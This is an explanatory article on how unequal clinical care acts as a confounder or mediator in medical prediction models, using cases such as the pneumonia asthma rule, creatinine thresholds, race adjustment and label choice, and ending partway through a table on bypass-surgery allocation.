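# Unequal Clinical Care as a Confounder in Medical Prediction Models

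## What does a clinical prediction model learn from medical records?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses characteristics such as age, symptoms and blood pressure to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease now (a diagnostic model) or will have a particular outcome later (a prognostic model). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, although very few models reach routine practice. Many models learn from the records of patients whom doctors were already testing and treating. How much care each patient received depended on how ill they were, and often on the group they belonged to, so a model can treat an effect of care as a fact about the patient.

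*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

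The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Its researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, and they had no way to check them for similar patterns. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose asthma weight they could correct by hand. The rule harmed no patients, so nobody has measured how much harm it would have done.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The dataset's 46 features do not include admission to intensive care, so the model could not separate the effect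 of asthma from that of the treatment that came with it. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but only if someone notices the error and knows its direction. Even then, the size of the corrected effect is a matter of judgement.

### Features, labels and training

To build a model from electronic health records, researchers first choose the features, the facts available when the prediction is made. They then choose the label, the recorded outcome the model will predict. The label may differ from the patient's true state. For example, a patient with undiagnosed cancer is labeled "no cancer". Such a model can be small. The first version of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, used five yes/no features, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh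 and colleagues, 2026). These were age under twelve months, a combined category of sex and circumcision, race, fever above 39°C, and the absence of another source of fever. The calculator recommends taking a urine sample by catheter when the predicted probability of infection is 2% or more.

Training means choosing the model's numerical weights so that its probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression the probability *p* depends on a weighted sum of the features:

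log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

In the pneumonia data, the average death rate of about 10% corresponds to a sum of roughly −2.2. A feature that adds 1 to the sum raises a patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to about 23%. Neural networks and other machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they still estimate P(label | features), the frequency of the recorded outcome among patients with those features, under whatever care they received. The fitting does not distinguish a feature that protects patients from one that leads to good treatment.

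The features also reflect the care patients received. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. A missing test is also informative. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model of Caruana and colleagues assigned a lower risk to those patients, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. Information about care is often the best predictor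 in the record, so a model trained to fit the data will use it.

### Scoring a model

Researchers score a finished model mainly on two properties. The first is discrimination, the extent to which the model gives higher probabilities to patients who have the outcome than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If one patient with the outcome and one without are picked at random, the AUROC is the chance that the model gives the higher probability to the patient with the outcome. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women.

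Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. The simplest summary of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number predicted. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23. The women had 434 malignant tumours, but the model's probabilities added up to about 353, so it underestimated the risk. A model can discriminate well even when its calibration is very poor. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, but even a woman with an obvious cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

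A model also needs testing on data it was not trained on, because training can fit accidents of a particular sample, which is called overfitting. When Collins and colleagues developed models on small samples of trauma patients and scored them on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model developed on all 20,207 patients. Internal validation corrects for overfitting by resampling or dividing the original data. External validation uses patients from another place or period, and its results can vary considerably. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.82 at one American site and 0.92 at another. Collins and colleagues conclude that no model can be considered permanently valid.

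None of these checks would have revealed the asthma rule. They all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which already include the effect of intensive care. A logistic regression with an asthma term will have an observed-to-expected ratio of exactly 1 among the asthma patients in its training data, because the standard fitting procedure forces the observed and expected totals to match. External validation would not help either if the second hospital also sent its asthma patients to intensive care.

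### Severity, treatment and survival in a causal graph

To state what went wrong one needs a way to write down which variables affect which. A causal graph does this with arrows. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, introduce the subject with three variables that suit the present purpose: the severity of a disease, the treatment and the patient's survival. Suppose that severity affects both the treatment a patient gets and the chance of survival, and that treatment affects survival:

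severity → treatment, severity → survival, treatment → survival

A variable's role in this graph depends on the question. If the question is how treatment affects survival, severity is a confounder, a common cause of both. It makes treatment and survival associated even if the treatment does nothing, and where doctors treat the sickest patients most, a useful drug can look harmful. The association runs along the path treatment ← severity → survival. This is a back-door path, which *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 1995, online 2013) defines as a path from one variable to another that contains an arrow into the first.

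In a study of how severity affects survival, treatment is a mediator, meaning that severity affects survival partly by changing the treatment patients receive. Comparing only patients who had the same treatment would remove that part of the effect. In the pneumonia data, treatment similarly mediated the effect of asthma on survival, because asthma led to intensive care, which improved survival.

Survival is a collider, because both severity and treatment affect it. Selecting patients on a collider creates associations that did not exist before. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets treated, and each arm has 100 severe and 100 mild cases. Among the severe cases, 60 survive with treatment and 20 without. Among the mild cases, 95 survive with treatment and 90 without. A researcher who studies only the survivors will find that 75% of the severe cases were treated, against 51% of the mild ones,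 and may conclude that doctors favoured severe cases, even though treatment was random.

### Seeing a treatment and setting it

Galles and Pearl explain the difference between observing and acting with a garden sprinkler. Somebody who sees that a sprinkler is on may infer that the season is dry. Somebody who turns it on learns nothing about the season. They write the action as do(*X* = *x*), and in the graph it deletes every arrow into *X* and fixes its value. For treatment, do(treatment) removes the arrow from severity, as if an outside hand had assigned the treatment regardless of how ill the patient was. If severity is the only confounder, the two probabilities of survival are:

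P(survival | treatment) = Σ P(survival | treatment, severity) × P(severity | treatment)

P(survival | do(treatment)) = Σ P(survival | treatment, severity) × P(severity)

Both sums run over the levels of severity and differ only in the last factor. The first weights each level by how common it is among patients who got this treatment, and the second by how common it is among all patients.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a 1986 comparison of open surgery and a less invasive keyhole procedure for removing kidney stones. Doctors tended to use the keyhole procedure for small stones, which are easier to clear. The last row below applies the second formula to the figures Glymour gives.

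| Patients | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 93.1% cleared | 86.7% cleared |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| All, as observed | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| All, with treatment set by do( ) | 83.3% | 77.9% |

Open surgery did better with both small and large stones, but it looks worse in the raw totals. The correction was possible because the doctors had recorded stone size and had used both procedures on stones of each size. Identification is the question of whether the data, however large the sample, and the stated assumptions together determine a quantity. If nobody had recorded stone size, data from more patients could not have settled which procedure was better.

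In the same notation, the pneumonia project's models estimated P(death | asthma), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(outpatient care)), the risk of death if it sent a patient with asthma home. The first quantity is the right one for a manager who only wants to forecast deaths while admissions go on as before, and the asthma rule is not an error for that purpose. It becomes an error when the hospital uses the prediction to decide whom to admit.

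### When the prediction changes the treatment

Most clinical models are meant to influence decisions, so using them changes the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a prediction can either prevent the predicted outcome or help cause it. A warning that a patient will probably return to hospital can prompt preventive help that keeps the patient well, while a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that would have saved the patient's life.

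van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model of the harmful sort may continue to score well. In their hypothetical example a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy and decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond better to radiotherapy.

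In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everybody gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, their survival falls to 30%, so 20 more of every 100 die within six months. The AUROC still rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

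A calibration check would detect a change here, since the model predicted 50 survivors in the fast group and only 30 lived. But a readmission model that predicts 30 returns and helps staff prevent 10 of them would show a similar discrepancy because it benefited patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes and was therefore useless for the decision. They also show that a rise or fall in AUROC can reveal harm if one knows whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. That result assumes a single yes/no feature and a uniform past policy, conditions that few hospitals have met.

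The same paper also discusses unequal past care. If a hospital undertreated one group, an accurate model will predict poorer outcomes for that group than for similar patients outside it. Clinicians who reserve a scarce treatment for patients with the best predicted outcomes will then withhold it from the group that was already undertreated.

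## How does unequal care become a confounder?

The asthma rule arose because one diagnosis led to better care. Membership of a social group can distort the data in a similar way if doctors treat equally ill patients differently. Researchers call a characteristic such as race, sex or deprivation a protected attribute when unequal treatment on that basis is a fairness concern. The level of care is how much testing, monitoring and treatment a patient received, and how good it was. It enters a hospital's data through these arrows:

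- severity → level of care ← group
- severity → outcome ← level of care
- severity → recorded features ← level of care
- outcome → label ← level of care

The arrow from group to care means that doctors may give less care to members of one group than to equally ill members of another. Care affects both recovery and the medical record, since it determines which tests and diagnoses are recorded and treatment can change test results.

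Care is a mediator between a patient's group and the outcome, on the path group → care → outcome. Carey and Wu call an effect that travels through a mediator an indirect effect. Care also confounds the relationship between a recorded feature and the outcome if it affects both, on the back-door path feature ← care → outcome. For example, a patient whom doctors follow closely will have more entries in the record and may also live longer, so a model can associate having more entries with survival.

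Care that a patient received before the prediction can shape the features and so act as a confounder. Later care cannot change features already in the record, and acts as a mediator instead. The same inequality often acts in both ways, because a patient who had poor access to care last year will probably have poor access next year.

Severity remains the confounder when researchers measure how well the care works, because doctors treat sicker patients more often. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication.

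### Two identical groups with unequal care

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of equal size, A and B. In each group half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Without care, 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild cases die, and care halves both figures. The groups are biologically identical, but the hospital gives less care to group B. At each level of severity,

observed mortality = mortality without care × (1 − ½ × share of patients who received care)

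| Patients | Received care | Mortality without care | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, severe | 90% | 40% | 22% |
| Group A, mild | 30% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Group A, all | 60% | 25% | 15.25% |
| Group B, severe | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| Group B, mild | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Group B, all | 35% | 25% | 18.75% |

Mortality is 3.5 percentage points higher in group B, entirely because of differences in care. A model that includes group as a feature would learn to predict a higher risk of death for patients in group B. That prediction is correct for this hospital, but the higher risk has nothing to do with the patients' biology.

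Care also distorts the apparent importance of severity. Without care, severe cases die 4 times as often as mild ones. The hospital concentrates its care on the severe cases, which shrinks the ratio to about 2.6 in group A and 2.9 in group B. A researcher who fitted a separate model to each group might conclude that severity matters more in group B, even though the difference comes from how the hospital allocated care.

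The same figures show confounding by indication. In group A, 16.25% of the patients who received care died, compared with 13.75% of those who did not, so care that halves mortality appears to increase it. This happens because three quarters of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with one eighth of the untreated patients. In group B, 17.9% died with care and 19.2% died without it, so the care appears to help very little.

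Suppose the hospital takes a follow-up blood sample from everybody who receives care and from nobody else. The sample does nothing for the patient, but care confounds its relationship with death. Among severe cases, 20% of patients with a sample die, compared with 40% of those without one, so a model will treat the sample as strong evidence of low risk. If another hospital took samples from everybody, the model would give that hospital's untreated severe patients a 20% risk of death, half the true figure.

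### Creatinine and the start of treatment

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of treatment in real hospital records. They used an interpretable model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, and searched the curves for sudden jumps and for stretches where a worse test result was associated with a lower risk of death.

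Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. APACHE II, a common severity score in intensive care, assigns more risk as creatinine rises and has a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. In MIMIC-IV, a dataset from the intensive care units of a single hospital system, mortality risk peaked at about that threshold and fell as creatinine rose further. Doctors also used more continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, in the range where risk fell.

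The likely explanation is that patients below the threshold are mostly untreated, while those above it get a treatment that lowers their risk below that of less ill patients. Lengerich and colleagues tested this in simulations that combined four assumptions about how a treatment helps patients with two assumptions about how closely doctors follow a threshold. If doctors strictly followed a threshold that was too high, the simulations showed a sudden drop in risk. If doctors followed it more loosely, risk rose and then fell, as in the creatinine curve.

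The simulations show that treatment could produce this shape, and the dialysis data show that treatment became more common in the range where the shape appears. Other causes may also contribute. For example, patients on long-term dialysis can be stable for years with high creatinine, and a model can correct for this only if the record distinguishes them from patients whose kidneys have just failed.

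Dialysis is a mediator between an early creatinine reading and death, because the reading prompts the treatment. For a reading taken after treatment has begun, dialysis is a confounder, because it has lowered the reading by removing creatinine from the blood and has also changed the patient's chance of survival.

Blood sodium follows a similar pattern. The healthy range is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rises above it. But in three versions of the MIMIC data, together spanning about three decades, the risk fell again above about 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels. Using a model trained on these data to rank patients carries the same danger as the asthma rule.

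Better medicine does not necessarily reduce the distortion. Blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, lost most of its sharp effect on risk between the oldest and newest MIMIC data, probably because doctors had stopped relying on it alone. But the paradoxical fall in risk at high creatinine became stronger over the same period, and Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to more effective treatment.

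They also found that, in pneumonia records from 1989, men's risk rose quickly with blood urea nitrogen and levelled off at about 40 mg/dL, while women's risk rose continuously from 30 to 50 mg/dL. The researchers suggest that doctors followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men. If so, men and women with the same test result received different care, as patients with the same severity do in the two-group example. The only evidence for this is the shape of the curves, which a biological difference between men and women might also affect.

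### Why adding treatment to the features is not enough

Chen and colleagues warn that recording the treatment and giving it to the model as another feature may not be enough, because a feature that mediates an effect needs different handling from one that confounds it. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out a practical obstacle: a model can use treatments the patient is already receiving, but nobody knows at the time of prediction which ones will begin later.

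Developers often ignore these later treatments. For example, QRISK3 calculates the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers studied people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored any statins these people began later. The calculated risk is therefore the risk in a population where some people received preventive treatment. If statins work, this risk is lower than it would be without them, and a doctor who reads it as the risk without statins may undertreat patients.

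As van Geloven and colleagues explain, such predictions hold in a new setting only if the treatment policy is similar there. The proportion of patients who start treatment must match in every subgroup defined by the model's features, not just overall. In the two-group example, suppose the hospital stops undertreating group B and gives it the same care as group A. The model will still predict 28% mortality for severe cases in group B, but only 22% will die, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.79.

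### Deleting the protected attribute

Doctors and researchers disagree about whether clinical models should use race. Deleting it is simple, and in the two-group example it gives equally ill patients equal predictions. A model that uses only severity predicts 25% mortality for every severe case and 9% for every mild one.

But these figures are averages over two policies of care. As forecasts, they are too high for group A and too low for group B, and the 25% is far below the 40% of severe patients who would die without care. The predicted risk for severe cases is 2.8 times the risk for mild cases, instead of 4 times, because care depends on severity as well as on group, and severity is still in the model.

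Real records also contain other features that reveal the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the prediction from features *x* as a weighted average over groups:

P(label | *x*) = Σ P(label | *x*, group) × P(group | *x*)

Suppose a severely ill patient's features make it 90% likely that the patient belongs to group B. The model will then predict 0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 22% = 27.4%, close to the 28% it would predict if group B were recorded. If the features give no information about group, the model predicts the average of 25%.

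How much the features reveal about a patient's group varies widely. Jones and Glocker trained models to identify patients' groups from medical images alone. Models given chest X-rays identified sex with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 and distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95. Models given photographs of the retina identified sex with an AUROC of only 0.64.

A further experiment tested whether this affects diagnosis. In each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. They trained disease models on the altered data and tested them on the correct labels. Where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9, the models lost no significant accuracy, since the group with altered labels benefited from what the models learned from the other group. Where it was higher, accuracy fell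 mainly for the group with altered labels, because the models had learned a separate rule for that group without being given data on group membership.

Deleting race from a model can also do harm when another feature is less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants reported a family history of the disease less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and answered "don't know" more often, even though their rate of cancer was slightly higher. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

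A model without race gave family history the same weight for everybody, raising the odds by 26%. It underestimated the risk of Black participants and overestimated that of white participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight of family history differ by race, calibration improved for both groups. The AUROC for Black participants rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.611, but Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. A screening programme that used the model without race would therefore have offered fewer places to Black patients than one that used the model with race.

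Unequal care is only one possible source of this gap. Clinicians may ask some patients about their relatives less often, but the participants in this study answered a questionnaire, so the gap also reflects what they knew about their relatives' health. Relatives with poor access to care may never have been diagnosed. The gap also doesn't imply that models should always include race. Zink and colleagues note that adjusting for race may not improve predictions if the label is biased, and that it can perpetuate disparities in some settings.

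### When the label decides who is disadvantaged

In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2020), Park, Singh and colleagues examined 42,525 patients with opioid use disorder on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. After diagnosis, 24.1% of white patients and 8.6% of Black patients received medication-assisted treatment, which has good evidence behind it. After the researchers adjusted for recorded clinical factors and earlier use of health services, white patients still had about 3.2 times the odds of receiving it that Black patients had. This odds ratio measures unequal care only if the adjustment captured every legitimate reason for the difference, which Park and colleagues state as an assumption.

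They imagined a health system with too few treatment places and a model that picks out the patients at highest risk. Insurance claims contain no direct measure of that risk, so they tried four labels. Each defined high risk as being in the top tenth of patients on one measure:

- total cost of health care
- cost of outpatient emergency visits
- cost of emergency psychiatric admissions
- number of psychiatric diagnoses

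Being classified as high risk counts as an advantage here because it leads to treatment. The two psychiatric labels favoured white patients, while the two labels based on total and emergency-visit costs favoured Black patients.

One possible reason is that care affects both the outcome and the label. Patients who received the treatment had fewer emergency visits and lower costs, so undertreatment may have raised Black patients' costs and made them look like a higher-risk group. A psychiatric diagnosis, however, requires contact with a clinician. Black patients had slightly fewer of these diagnoses on average (1.1 against 1.3), and a model trained on the count will score patients with less contact as less ill. The claims cannot show how much of the gap reflects missing contact rather than a real difference in psychiatric illness.

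Even under a label that selects more Black patients, they may still have to be sicker than white patients to be selected. Among the patients whom the total-cost model classified as high risk, the average score for other illnesses was 3.4 for Black patients and 2.6 for white patients. The size of the disparity also depends on the fairness measure. For the emergency-visit label, the proportion of patients classified as high risk differed between the two groups, but the proportion of truly high-cost patients whom the model found differed little.

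Park and colleagues then applied reweighing, a standard correction that weights training examples so that group and label are no longer associated. With the total-cost label, the corrected model identified 8 fewer Black patients and 37 more white patients whose costs were in fact high. The correction narrowed the statistical gap by shifting places to white patients, who already received treatment almost three times as often as Black patients. The researchers recommend choosing the label closest to the clinical problem, here a psychiatric one. That is reasonable if the label records illness equally well in both groups, but they had no unbiased measure to check this against.

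### Biases that look alike

A correction can fail in this way because researchers cannot tell from the data which causal graph produced them. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) makes the general argument for medical images. It distinguishes three ways in which group membership can become associated with the label: the disease may be more common in one group, it may look different between groups, or clinicians may label it by different criteria. Unequal care can cause any of the three, and each needs a different correction.

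| What differs between groups | Example with an unfair cause | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of the disease | Unequal access to skin clinics determines who appears in the data | Collect more data, rebalance the groups or remove group information |
| Appearance of the disease | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages | Collect better data |
| Labelling of the disease | Software extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in some languages | Relabel everybody by one policy |

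For each example, Jones and colleagues give a counterpart with a legitimate cause. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs. Doctors may reasonably consider age when they decide whether a scan shows osteoporosis. In these cases the model should use the group information, and removing it would make the predictions worse. The graph with the fair cause and the graph with the unfair one can fit the same data equally well, so researchers need outside knowledge to choose between them.

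Suppose an analyst of the two-group example knows only that mortality is 15.25% in group A and 18.75% in group B. Unequal care could produce these figures, but so could equal care at group A's level if about 76% of group B's patients were severe cases. The model should keep its higher prediction for group B if the difference comes from real illness, but under unequal care the higher prediction reflects undertreatment.

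In fair representation learning, a more thorough form of deletion, researchers try to remove every trace of group membership from the information a model uses. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing information the model would have used makes it less accurate when it is tested on data with the same biases as its training data. In the example, group membership helps to predict death while the hospital treats the groups unequally, so a model that cannot use it will predict less accurately. The method can improve accuracy only if the bias is absent when doctors use the model.

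To test that situation, the researchers inserted each of the three biases into medical image datasets and tested the models on unaltered images. Across 660 training runs, removing group information helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the disease looked different between groups and group membership was easy to detect in the images. It helped little when prevalence or labelling differed. A year earlier, *No Fair Lunch* had suggested almost the reverse, that the method was most promising when prevalence differed and that differences in appearance were the hardest to repair. When group membership was hard to detect in the images, the method substantially worsened predictions for both groups.

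## How can unequal care be measured when patients also differ in how ill they are?

In the two-group example, 60% of group A and 35% of group B received care. The raw gap of 25 percentage points is a fair measure of unequal treatment only because both groups had the same mix of severe and mild cases. If every patient in group B were severely ill, the hospital would treat 60% of them, and the raw gap would disappear even though a severely ill patient would still have a 90% chance of care in group A and a 60% chance in group B. Differences in need can also look like neglect, since a hospital that allocates care by severity alone will give less of it to a healthier group.

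An estimate therefore has to compare equally ill patients. If researchers can observe severity, they can take the gap at each level and average it over a common mix of patients:

care gap = Σ [P(care | group A, severity) − P(care | group B, severity)] × P(severity)

With half the patients severe, this gives ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25 points, whatever the mix of severity within each group. This corresponds to the arrow from group to care in the causal graph and leaves out any injustice that made one group sicker in the first place. It is a gap in care, whereas the intensive-care studies reviewed in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) divide up gaps in mortality. Severity is hard to measure because hospitals record test results and diagnoses, which are imperfect measures of how ill a patient is.

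### Care that follows a protocol

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying care that every patient should receive equally often. Patients on a ventilator depend on nurses to turn them in bed and clean their mouths, and a protocol sets how often nurses should do both. Sicker patients may need more dialysis, but the turning schedule is much the same for everyone, so differences in need are less likely to explain departures from it. Departures are common. In a survey of 161 hospital nurses, *Examining the Relationship Between Hospital Nurses' Structural Empowerment, Missed Nursing Care* (2025), 73% reported that mouth care was missed at least occasionally and 66% said the same of two-hourly turning, compared with 24% for vital signs.

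*Care Phenotypes In Critical Care* (2025) applies this idea to 8,919 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV. Angelotti, Gallifant and colleagues had analyzed the same cohort earlier in *Examining social determinants of care in ventilated patients in critical care* (2024). They compared the number of turns nurses documented each day with simulated numbers based on the local protocol, and found poor adherence. They then ranked patients by weight and by the average interval between turns, and used regression to see whether one rank predicted the other.

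Heavier patients waited longer to be turned. In the 2025 analysis, which compares equally sick patients, each ten-percentile increase in weight lengthened the interval between turns by about 0.8 percentiles, which makes a difference of fewer than eight percentiles between the lightest and heaviest patients. In the 2024 analysis, weight explained less than 2% of the variation in turning, so nearly all of it had other causes.

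Heavy patients may wait longer to be turned because turning them takes more staff, rather than because of prejudice, but they still get less care. Patients who waited longer to be turned also tended to wait longer for mouth care, with each five-percentile increase in the first wait matched by an increase of about one percentile in the second. Since mouth care involves no lifting, this suggests that some patients get less attention in general, or that some nurses document less. In the database, a turn that nobody documented looks the same as one that never happened.

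The researchers found evidence of unequal care by weight only; the two published abstracts give no result for race or sex. The researchers wanted to avoid demographic labels, which they consider inaccurate, and proposed grouping patients by the quality of care they received.

### Adjusting for severity with targeted learning

Most care has no fixed schedule, so researchers have to adjust for how ill each patient was. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) studied 23,426 adults in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. For the first 24 hours, they counted how often staff recorded each vital sign and laboratory test, and how many hours had no reading of a given vital sign. They adjusted for two standard severity scores, SOFA and SAPS II, and for other demographic characteristics.

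An ordinary regression gives the wrong answer if the true relationship between severity and monitoring does not have the shape the regression assumes. Shi and colleagues used targeted learning, which combines flexible machine-learning models with a correction aimed at the one quantity of interest. For the comparison of Black and white patients it works as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts the number of readings from a patient's group, severity scores and other characteristics.
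2. Use the model to predict the readings of every patient in the study as if they were all white, then as if they were all Black, and average each set of predictions.
3. Fit a second model that estimates how likely a patient with given severity scores and other characteristics is to belong to each group.
4. Use the second model to correct the first one's predictions.
5. Average the corrected predictions, take the difference between the groups and calculate its standard error.

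In its simplest form, the correction for a group is

corrected prediction = first prediction + ε / P(group | severity, other characteristics)

The method chooses ε so that the first model's errors for the group's actual members add up to zero after each error is divided by that patient's probability of being in the group. If only 5% of patients with certain characteristics are Black, each Black patient among them counts 20 times, because the data contain few others like them. The estimate approaches the right answer in large samples if either of the two models is correct, a property called double robustness. This property doesn't help if the records omit something that affects both group membership and monitoring, or if the severity scores measure illness badly.

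| Groups compared | Reading | Adjusted average in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black patients | Blood pressure | 34.2 and 32.8 |
| White and Black patients | Oxygen saturation | 30.6 and 28.8 |
| White and Black patients | Temperature | 11.7 and 9.7 |
| Men and women | Temperature | 12.2 and 11.3 |
| Aged 65 or over and aged 18 to 30 | Temperature | 12.2 and 9.7 |

Black patients had 4% fewer blood pressure readings and 18% fewer temperature readings than white patients. Hispanic patients had 5% fewer blood pressure readings. The number of laboratory tests did not differ consistently by race, although Black patients had slightly fewer haematocrit tests (2.5 against 2.8). The result for sex is weaker than the table suggests, because men and women had similar numbers of all vital-sign readings except temperature. Men had slightly more gaps overall.

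Older patients had fewer laboratory tests than younger ones, but more vital-sign readings and fewer gaps, which contrasts with reports of ageism elsewhere in medicine. There was no consistent pattern by insurance, language, marital status or religion.

Some of these gaps may be larger or smaller than they appear. SOFA and SAPS II are calculated from vital signs and laboratory results, so a patient whom staff measure less often is less likely to have their worst value recorded and may look healthier than they are. Adjusting for these scores would then partly mistake unequal monitoring for lower need and shrink the estimated gap. However, Shi and colleagues do not list diagnosis among the variables they adjusted for. If one group had more heart surgery, for instance, staff might have had good reason to monitor it more closely. The study also included only patients with an arterial line, a tube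 used to monitor blood pressure continuously. Doctors decide who gets one, so selection into the study may depend on both illness and group.

It is also unclear whether the missing readings did any harm, because Shi and colleagues did not test whether less monitoring led to more deaths in any group. A model that used only the numbers of readings and gaps predicted death in the next 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76, but this may be simply because staff watch the sickest patients most closely. A model based on the clinical values reached 0.85, and adding the measurement patterns raised this to 0.86, which was not a statistically significant difference.

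### Comparing patients who would benefit equally

A particular treatment may help only one of two equally ill patients, so severity is only a proxy for who needs it. *Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared patients by how they would respond to treatment. The study covered 21,213 people with coronary artery disease at a New York hospital. Of these, 29% had bypass surgery and the rest had a less invasive procedure that widens the artery from inside. Bypass surgery has better long-term results in most studies, but it costs more and requires a longer hospital stay.

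The outcome was a heart attack within a year. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one after bypass surgery and one after the artery-widening procedure. These place each patient in one of four groups, or strata: both procedures would prevent a heart attack, only bypass would, only artery widening would, or neither would. Under a criterion called principal fairness, men and women in the same stratum should be equally likely to get bypass surgery, and so should Black and non-Black patients in the same stratum.

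Nobody can observe a patient's stratum, because each patient had only one of the procedures. Zhang and colleagues estimated it with three models: the risk of a heart attack after bypass surgery, the risk after artery widening, and the probability that doctors would choose bypass. Suppose a patient's records imply a 10% risk after bypass and a 30% risk after artery widening. The probability that only bypass would work is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. The probability that both would work is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, which leaves 7% for artery widening alone and 3% for neither. The bypass rate in a stratum is an average over patients, weighted by these probabilities:

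P(bypass | stratum, group) = Σ P(bypass | patient's records) × P(stratum | patient's records) / Σ P(stratum | patient's records)

Both sums run over the patients in one group, such as women.

| Stratum | Bypass rate, women and men | Bypass rate, Black patients and others |
|---|---|---|
| Both procedures work | 25.2% and 29.6% | 23.5% and 28.9% |
| Only bypass works | 16.8% and 24.5% | 15.4% and 22.7% |
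| Only artery widening works | 28.1% and 26.5% (not significant) | 26.0% and 27.2% (not significant) |
| Neither works | 32.7% and 34.0% (not significant) | 26.6% and 35.3% |

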